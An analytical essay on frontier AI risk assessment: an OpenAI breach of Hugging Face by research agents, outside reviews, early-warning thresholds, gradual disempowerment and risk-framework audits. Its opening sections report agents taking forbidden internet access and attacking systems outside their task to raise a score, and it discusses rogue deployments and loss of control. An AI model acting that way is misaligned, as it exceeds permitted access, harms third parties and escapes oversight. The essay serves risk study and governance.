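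OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The monitoring should therefore detect a repeat of the July incident, though it may do much worse on a failure that nobody has seen. OpenAI also says that it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response to the early signs, so its account of the organisational failures is less complete than its account of the technical ones.

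Outside investigators could not fill this gap. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. But OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, and their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and remedies or, according to METR (2026), the effectiveness of the safeguards. OpenAI did let the researchers come back twice when their first set of data proved inadequate, and gave them over a thousand transcripts.

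Anthropic's recent dealings with METR show how much the terms of a review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. In October, CNA reported (*Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*) that six METR staff would have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors and could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

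Redactions can still remove important evidence. In a separate project, published in November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

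These reviews have led to disagreement. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that is the only judge of whether it has reached its own threshold has an incentive to decide that it hasn't.

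Invited reviewers see what a company agrees to show them. Prosecutors can demand more, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident.

### Whether a better capability test would have helped

A more accurate measure of the models' hacking ability would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI was already measuring that ability, had removed its usual filters to see the most the models could do, and expected them to be good at finding security flaws. Its mistake was to put them behind a shared service that had such flaws.

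OpenAI may have underestimated the models, since it would otherwise have been expected to build a stronger barrier. The company says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. But by 5 July its responders had direct evidence that the models could take over Artifactory, and they learned more from this than they would have from a higher ExploitGym score.

Two other kinds of test might have helped. In one, a security team, perhaps with a model's help, tries to break through the barrier before the evaluation starts. OpenAI now plans to do this regularly. The other tests what a model tends to do when it gets stuck. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task.

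In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, running a model with the software and standing instructions of Codex, the company's coding product, instead of the simpler instructions it uses for research models, could cut the rate of such attacks to under 1% of its earlier level. But a company can't always test a model this way, because instructions that restrain a model may also hide what it can do. A test that has to run without them needs a correspondingly stronger barrier around it.

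OpenAI's poor arrangements only partly explain the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models were too willing to cross boundaries in pursuit of a score. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. A better-behaved model would have been safer behind the same weak barrier. But OpenAI helped to produce the models' behaviour, because it set the training tasks and missed the signs that training was rewarding the wrong things.

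The general hazard was also public knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had concluded in its Frontier Risk Report, two months before the breach, that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR reached this conclusion by studying the models together with how companies monitored them, which a capability score does not measure.

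### Measuring an organisation

A sceptic could object that organisational quality doesn't belong in a risk assessment because nobody can measure it as precisely as a test score, and attempts to do so invite box-ticking. A company can appoint a risk officer and ignore her advice, or write an excellent escalation policy that nobody reads. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, reporting and governance out of their survey to keep its scope manageable.

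The objection is strongest against measures that only count documents, and weaker against drills and records of what people did. Some of these records are leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, and others are lagging indicators, which change only afterwards.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for testing (leading) | Days between the final version of a model and the release decision | A long test is worth little if the team is tiny or managers will launch regardless |
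| Open exceptions (leading) | Number and age of temporary permissions, such as internet access for one test | Managers can shorten the list by making an exception permanent |
| Power to stop (leading) | Minutes from a junior tester's order to a complete halt, in an unannounced drill | Staff may obey in a drill but hesitate when a launch is at stake |
| Time from discovery to disclosure (lagging) | Days between finding an incident and telling the people affected | A company that isn't looking discovers its incidents late, and the clock starts late too |

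The July breach shows that the disclosure figure can be misleading on its own. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public one day later, which is excellent. But nine days had passed since the first intrusion, and nearly eight weeks since a team first saw agents with forbidden internet access. Companies should therefore publish all the dates, from the first sign to the disclosure.

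Incident counts are also hard to interpret. A company that reports 30 near-misses in a year may be more dangerous than one that reports none, or may just be looking harder for them. If regulators or customers reward low counts, staff will learn not to report incidents. A safer measure is what the company did about each report and how long it took.

Indicators also cost money to maintain. Mengesha warns that without steady investment they become periodic check-ins that give no early warning, and that frequent false alarms create pressure to relax the standards. Surprise checks by outsiders would help, as would changing some drills each year so that staff can't rehearse for them.

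The most useful figure might be how often managers stop a release when testers object, which is where Alder and Birch differed. A company could record every serious objection, the decision that followed, and the reason for it. There would be few cases to count. If managers overruled testers in three of four, the true rate of overruling could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. But an outside reviewer could read all four decisions in an afternoon, and would probably learn more from the reasons than from the rate.

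## Long-run risk that builds up across releases

A company can stop every release its testers object to and still contribute to a disaster, if the danger builds up over many releases or years. In 2001, the Pentagon created a category roughly similar to this long-run risk and called it "future challenges risk". In AI, long-run risk takes three forms.

| Form | Example | Why an assessment of one release misses it |
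|---|---|---|
| Small risks that add up | Each release has a small chance of causing a disaster | Each chance looks acceptable on its own |
| Gradual change in society | Managers, officials and voters leave more and more decisions to AI | No single release causes the change |
| Abilities that grow between assessments | A developer tests a model in January and uses a much stronger one in June | The test result is out of date |

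### Small risks that add up

Suppose each release has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, and a developer makes 20 releases. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. A board that would never accept this total risk might still reach it by approving each release separately. To keep the total under 1%, the board would have to limit the risk from each release to about 0.05%.

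Real releases aren't independent, because a developer's models share training methods, safeguards and staff. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safeguards have a hidden flaw. With the flaw, each release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and without it the chance is zero. Each release then has a 0.5% risk, but the chance of at least one disaster in 20 releases is about 4.4%, compared with about 9.5% if the releases were independent. In the extreme case, where either every release would cause a disaster or none would, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.5%.

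If the releases continue regardless, the expected number of disasters is still 0.1 in all three cases. But when the risks are correlated, a developer that has one disaster is likely to have more unless it finds the cause. Correlation also makes a good safety record more informative. After ten safe releases, the chance of the hidden flaw falls from 5% to 1.8%, as long as the later models resemble the earlier ones.

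A rising risk would matter more than correlation. If the risk started at 0.5% and grew by a tenth with each release, perhaps because the models were becoming more capable, it would reach about 3% by the twentieth release, and the total risk across all twenty would be about 25%. Better safeguards could lower the risk instead. Nobody knows the risk of any real release, so these numbers only show how the total depends on the assumptions.

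The total risk also depends on the number of developers. If five developers each make 20 independent releases, and each release has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, each developer could honestly report a risk of 9.5%, but the chance of at least one disaster across all five would be 39%.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

These calculations treat each disaster as a separate event, but lesser harms could also combine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI system. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it might once have survived.

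Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and hackers can get into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or each other start to riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The weakest premise is that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a local crisis can spread, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be irreversible.

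A slow build-up can also lead to a sudden event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough abilities, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to lead to a loss of control. Each new permission might have been sensible when someone granted it. Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. That follows from repeated releases if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but it doesn't tell a planner whether to expect the threat in ten years or a thousand.

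### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future without any collapse. The paper observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate its people and keep them reasonably content.

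If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, people are needed less. Companies and countries that insist on keeping people in charge fall behind those that don't. Attempts to fix one problem may also make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income from the proceeds. The state would then no longer need revenue from the citizens who depend on it for their living.

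Gradual loss of control does not require an AI system to disobey anyone. Living standards might rise for years while people lost their influence. Every model might pass a test of whether it follows instructions, so such a test would miss the problem. Developers usually don't test for it in other ways either. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six kinds of catastrophic risk. Gradual loss of control is one of the three that frontier companies' capability tests typically leave out.

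The most doubtful premise is that institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed people's work. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that human officials, police and workers still run those countries. That is true, so history contains no clear test of the premise.

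In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise, protest and fight over AI, which could slow its spread or change its direction. This is a fair criticism of any account in which society moves towards disaster with little opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies would counter it by using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Conflict might not make people safer either, since a country in turmoil could give more power to automated police. Jedlička's argument makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

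Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lose any realistic way to get it back, so heavy dependence on AI is not enough by itself. A hospital that uses AI to plan its rotas can go back to doing it by hand as long as someone on the staff still knows how. An assessor should therefore check both how much people use AI and whether they could still reverse the change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority.

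### How much a model line can grow between tests

The speed of these changes depends partly on how quickly AI models improve. METR tracks this with its 50% time horizon. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model line that a developer tests every six months may have grown by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, since the last test. (A model line is a developer's series of successive models.)

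| Time for task length to double | Growth over 3 months | Growth over 6 months | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

All three doubling times come from readings of METR's data. METR's original estimate was seven months. In January 2026 it revised its set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, interprets it as growth of about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. Other 2026 readings, including AISI's and Anthropic's, put the doubling time at about four months.

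METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The November figure shows no sign of this slowdown.

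The results for single models are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, growth from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months. METR's tests were near their ceiling when it measured this model. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe AI capabilities as getting harder to measure.

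In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the trend exaggerates what AI can do in real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes. The equivalent task length at OpenAI was 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the models' favour. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

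METR's own results support part of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Whether the benchmark trend or Naam's figures are the better guide probably depends on the danger. The benchmark trend seems more relevant to cyberattacks, because a hacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked. Naam's figures deserve more weight for AI that takes over a whole research programme, where someone has to judge which questions are worth asking.

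Developers also need to include unreleased models when they assess long-run risk, because an evaluator who tests only public models will miss them. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### AI that speeds up AI research

Doubling times could shorten further if AI does more of the research that produces new models. Anthropic publishes a research automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The company put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the increase is real.

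In an autumn study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still worked mainly as an assistant and seldom did research entirely by itself.

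This check also relies heavily on Anthropic's data, including its own index of benchmark scores. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but how much of it AI caused is much less certain.

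### Early-warning levels

A developer can allow for growth between tests by setting an early-warning level, a level of ability below its threshold at which it starts to prepare safeguards. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete 20-hour tasks, and the developer tests every six months and needs two months to install the safeguards. If a model falls just short of the early-warning level in one test, the developer won't start preparing until the next, so its models may improve for eight months before the safeguards are ready. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, it will quadruple in that time, so the early-warning level should be five hours. If the doubling time could be between 3.6 and 7 months, the right level is between 4.3 and 9.1 hours, and a cautious developer would choose 4.3.

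A developer could lower the alarm level further to allow for errors in the test. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the upper limit was 66 hours, 5.5 times as high. Allowing for an error of that size would reduce the five-hour level to under one hour. OpenAI's models passed that level in 2025, so the alarm would already have gone off and would give the developer no useful warning. More frequent tests, or safeguards that are ready sooner, would therefore help more than continuing to lower the level.

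Anthropic has set a threshold for its own research, which it will reach when AI speeds up the work enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold.

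METR's results don't settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, but the range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above two. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A developer could prevent much of this argument by promising to act when the top of the estimated range reaches the threshold, even if the best estimate is still below it.

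### Planning for several futures

Early-warning levels rely on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and forecasters disagree widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reviewed predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

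| Source of forecast | What it predicts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies, among others | Artificial general intelligence | Within one to four years |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | Artificial general intelligence | The 2030s |
| Large expert survey, median | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey, median | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

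Part of this spread comes from different definitions, and changing a question's wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training and the same data still disagree. Near-term forecasts can also be wrong. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts as a source of scenarios. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and an AI developer can plan in the same way. Suppose its best model can now complete tasks that take a person a week. That task length would have to double twice to reach about a month. This would take 14 months if each doubling takes seven months, about seven months at the latest measured pace, and under four months if AI research then doubled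 that pace. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready in time only in the slowest scenario. The developer could start building it now, or agree to pause if one of the faster scenarios came true.

The developer also needs reassessment triggers, events that make it reopen its plans before the next scheduled review. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half of the second threshold, but it includes work that Claude leads under supervision, which may not count as substantially automated. A developer should decide how to measure automation before it gets close to the trigger, because by then it will have more reason to prefer a convenient definition.

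### What companies and governments can measure

Claims about long-run risk are easy to dismiss, because a developer can't run an experiment today to see whether democracy will survive automation, and no company is responsible for what all companies do together. It would be unfair, for example, to hold one developer responsible for a country's tax system.

However, some steps in these arguments already leave evidence that people can collect.

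| Measure | Who could collect it |
|---|---|
| Growth in task length since the last assessment | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Estimated risk of each release, with a running total | Developers |
| Share of major business decisions made mainly by AI | Companies that use AI |
| Money that AI systems spend without human approval | Companies and banks |
| Share of national income that goes to workers | National statistics offices |

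Kulveit and colleagues propose versions of the last three. They note that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If it stayed there while AI took over much of the work, the economic part of their argument would look much weaker. If it fell sharply, their argument would become more plausible, though the political part would still need separate evidence.

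Developers can also look for signs that people are handing decisions over to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large set of real conversations with AI assistants. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, those with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time. The cause is uncertain, and people who send feedback may not be typical users. A developer would learn more by following the same people for a year or two and checking whether they could still make personal decisions on their own.

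Governments have to deal with the combined risk from all companies. Probably only a public body can make developers report in comparable terms, add up the results and decide how much total risk the public should bear. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to share data on research automation if its rivals don't, and suggest that governments could help arrange an exchange. Governments are also responsible for taxes, welfare and rules that reserve certain decisions for humans.

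Governments can't do all of this alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that limits AI may fall behind countries that don't, and they say nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Governments also stand to gain from AI that replaces officials and makes citizens easier to monitor, so courts, legislatures and independent statistics offices would need access to the figures too.

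## How broader risk frameworks are designed

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have managed large risks for decades, and mostly work in the same order. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson that found five common steps: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them, for instance with a safeguard) and monitoring the results. These steps contain eight jobs, which the table applies to an invented chlorine plant and to a typical AI safety framework that relies on capability thresholds.

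| Job | At the chlorine plant | In a threshold-based framework |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Leaks that could hurt staff or neighbours during the plant's lifetime | Sudden, very large harms, usually in two to four areas |
| Identify hazards | A corroded valve; a lorry that hits a tank | Hazards already on the list, with little search for others |
| Model the path to harm | The valve fails at night and the wind carries gas to nearby houses | Some threat models, few of them public |
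| Estimate the risk | A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of about 20 deaths | Usually skipped |
| Compare it with a limit | The regulator allows 1 in 100,000 | Compares ability with a threshold, not risk with a limit |
| Treat it | A second valve and gas alarms | Safeguards on the model and its weights |
| Assign responsibility | The plant manager answers for the valves | Often says how to approve a release, but seldom who owns each risk |
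| Monitor | Monthly inspections | Repeat tests of the model, but little tracking of attackers |

The last column generalises from the audit of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, and some companies do better on particular rows.

Skipping the estimate weakens the later steps. If the plant manager knew only that the valve could fail, she would have a reason to fit a second one, but she couldn't tell whether two were enough. Similarly, a developer whose model has passed a capability threshold adds safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough, without having said what level would be low enough. Campos and colleagues warn that risk can then keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate.

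### Five designs

Developers understandably skipped the estimate because they had no accident records to base it on. Broader frameworks deal with this problem in different ways, depending on what they assess. Campos and most of his co-authors work at the non-profit SaferAI, and their design starts with a limit on total risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) starts with a situation. Other designs start with a chain of events, an argument or a range of possible losses.

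| Design | What it assesses | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's framework | Total risk against a limit | Risk models, expert estimates, test scores | Paired rules: at this level of ability, this level of protection |
| Shanghai AI Lab's framework | A setting, a source of threat and an ability, taken together | Threat scenarios, tests of models | A green, yellow or red zone |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Chains of events | Lists of hazards, test results, expert judgement | Ranges for likelihood and severity |
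| Safety case | A claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Tests, safeguards, reasoning | A written argument that others can challenge |
| Scenarios with insurance methods | Losses across many users | Imagined events, data on who uses which model, past claims | A spread of possible yearly losses |

In SaferAI's framework, the limit on total risk is called a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then work out which test score would signal that much danger (a key risk indicator) and how good the safeguards must be at that score (a key control indicator). In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%.

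Once a developer has fixed two of the three quantities (risk tolerance, model abilities and safeguards), the third follows. If the tolerance is lower, the same model needs better safeguards. If no better safeguards exist, as is often the case for the worst risks, the developer has to limit the model's abilities. Most of this work doesn't require a finished model, so a developer can do it before the final training run, when there is less pressure to meet a launch date.

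A weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how much a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark adds to the chance of a real attack. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. They would prefer regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, for example, the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until AI has a comparable limit, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own and consult the public about it.

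Shanghai AI Lab's framework describes each threat by where the system is running, where the danger comes from, and which ability makes the harm possible. For example, a fraudster might use a persuasive model through a bank's customer service line. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a scenario that could lead to one. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone has to stop.

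Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models that were available by July 2025, all since overtaken by newer ones. None crossed a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The three questions improve on a list of dangerous abilities, but the experiments mostly measured the models, and the lab assigned zones to models too. The same model might belong in the green zone in a classroom and the yellow zone in a bank. The lab met this problem when it tested collusion, in which several agents work together to defraud people, and gave it no zone because a model's capability alone doesn't determine that risk.

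**Probabilistic risk assessment** became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and engineers now use it for nuclear plants. They map the ways a failure could unfold and multiply the chances along each path. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years, the backup pump fails to start one time in 50, and the operators miss the alarm one time in ten. The reactor would then overheat about once in 50,000 years.

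*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps this structure but changes how assessors fill it in. Assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, so that they also consider less well-known dangers. They then trace how these could lead to harm in society. Because records of failures are scarce, they place each risk in a broad band, such as a likelihood range whose upper end is ten times its lower end. They also record their assumptions and use a workbook to turn the results into a report card.

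Unlike a pump, an AI agent might look for a way round its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that AI systems can create paths to failure that nobody has mapped. Uncertainty also compounds along each path. If a path has four steps and the highest estimate of each step's probability is ten times the lowest, the highest estimate for the whole path could be 10,000 times the lowest.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the specific context in which people will use the system, so the argument can cover staff, permissions and monitoring as well as test scores. A safety case for a payroll agent, for example, might combine tests of the agent, a cap on the payments it can make, and a drill in which clerks have to spot incorrect payments.

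The main weakness of safety cases is that people who want to use a system can usually write a convincing argument that it is safe. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. AI developers would need reviewers who are rewarded for finding flaws in the argument. Developers may also lack some of the facts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* is addressed to developers of frontier models and not to companies that build products on them, although those companies often know the context best.

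Simulation can partly make up for a shortage of records. Few severe hurricanes have hit any one city, so insurers simulate thousands of storms, apply each one to a list of insured buildings, and count how often the losses would be ruinous. An AI assessor could do the same with imagined events, such as a faulty update to a model that 5,000 firms use. This would estimate the chance of many firms suffering losses at once, which can't be seen from the average loss. However, hurricane models are based on physics and measurements of real storms, and imagined AI events have no comparable basis. Past insurance claims are also a poor guide to a catastrophe larger than any insurer has paid for.

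A developer could combine these designs by using Shanghai AI Lab's three questions to write scenarios, estimating the risk of each in broad bands, comparing the total with a SaferAI-style tolerance, and putting the argument into a safety case for outsiders to challenge. Someone would still have to decide how much risk the public should bear, which is a political question.

### How developers' frameworks score

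Stelling and colleagues also used SaferAI's design as the standard for their audit of twelve companies' frameworks, published in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest score | Score with every company's best commitments combined |
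|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score three times the median. This suggests that many companies could do much better by adopting commitments others have already made. The gap is largest for governance, where companies can borrow practices such as internal audit from banks and airlines. The best existing commitments score lowest on risk analysis, probably because some of the methods it needs don't exist yet.

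The companies scored worst on finding unknown risks. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for committing to look for them, and the other three scored at most 10%. The usual method is open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a list of forbidden outcomes. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. An assessor might check what a model learned about biology in training and overlook that a user can now paste in the missing knowledge. Testers free to explore might notice this, and the developer could then revise its risk model.

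According to Stelling and colleagues, the trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions that a danger must meet under the April 2025 version, one of which is that it can be measured. OpenAI puts less understood dangers, such as models that copy themselves, into a separate research category. Requiring dangers to be measurable is reasonable for setting test thresholds, because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But using the same requirement to decide which dangers to worry about favours the hazards that evaluators already understand.

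Some companies do more after release. Meta scored 75% for its plans to add newly discovered risks to its risk models, though it adds them only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario. Most of the other companies scored 10% or less.

No company scored above 22% on setting a risk tolerance. Some say how much harm they consider severe. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what chance of such an event it would accept, so readers can't tell from these figures whether a 1 in 100 chance would be too high.

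There are good reasons to treat the scores with caution. SaferAI wrote the standard, carried out the audit and helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. It discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The ranking also depends on what the auditors count. Meta finished ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but an AI Lab Watch assessment that covered more than written commitments gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company with a low score may also be doing good work that it hasn't committed to in writing. The zeros for unknown risks are harder to discount, because even a brief commitment would have earned a few points.

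### Company policies and legal duties in late 2026

Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, too late for the audit. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version drops the company's promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic publicly explained this change at length. In its Risk Reports, which METR has reviewed, the company makes claims about the level of risk, which comes closer to the risk estimate that thresholds leave out. METR's objections show that outsiders can dispute such claims in detail. But an estimate achieves little if the company doesn't have to act when the estimated risk is too high. Anthropic could reply that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival. That is a good argument for companies to coordinate, but until they do, the public has a weaker promise.

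**OpenAI** has changed its practice more than its published thresholds. Most of its Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI said it would expand the framework to cover safeguards throughout training. It had already made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes AI systems harder to analyse.

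OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. During training, OpenAI can't yet be sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. A model that does practical work needs wider access, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the system around it. The evidence OpenAI needs therefore depends on the deployment context as well as on a test score.

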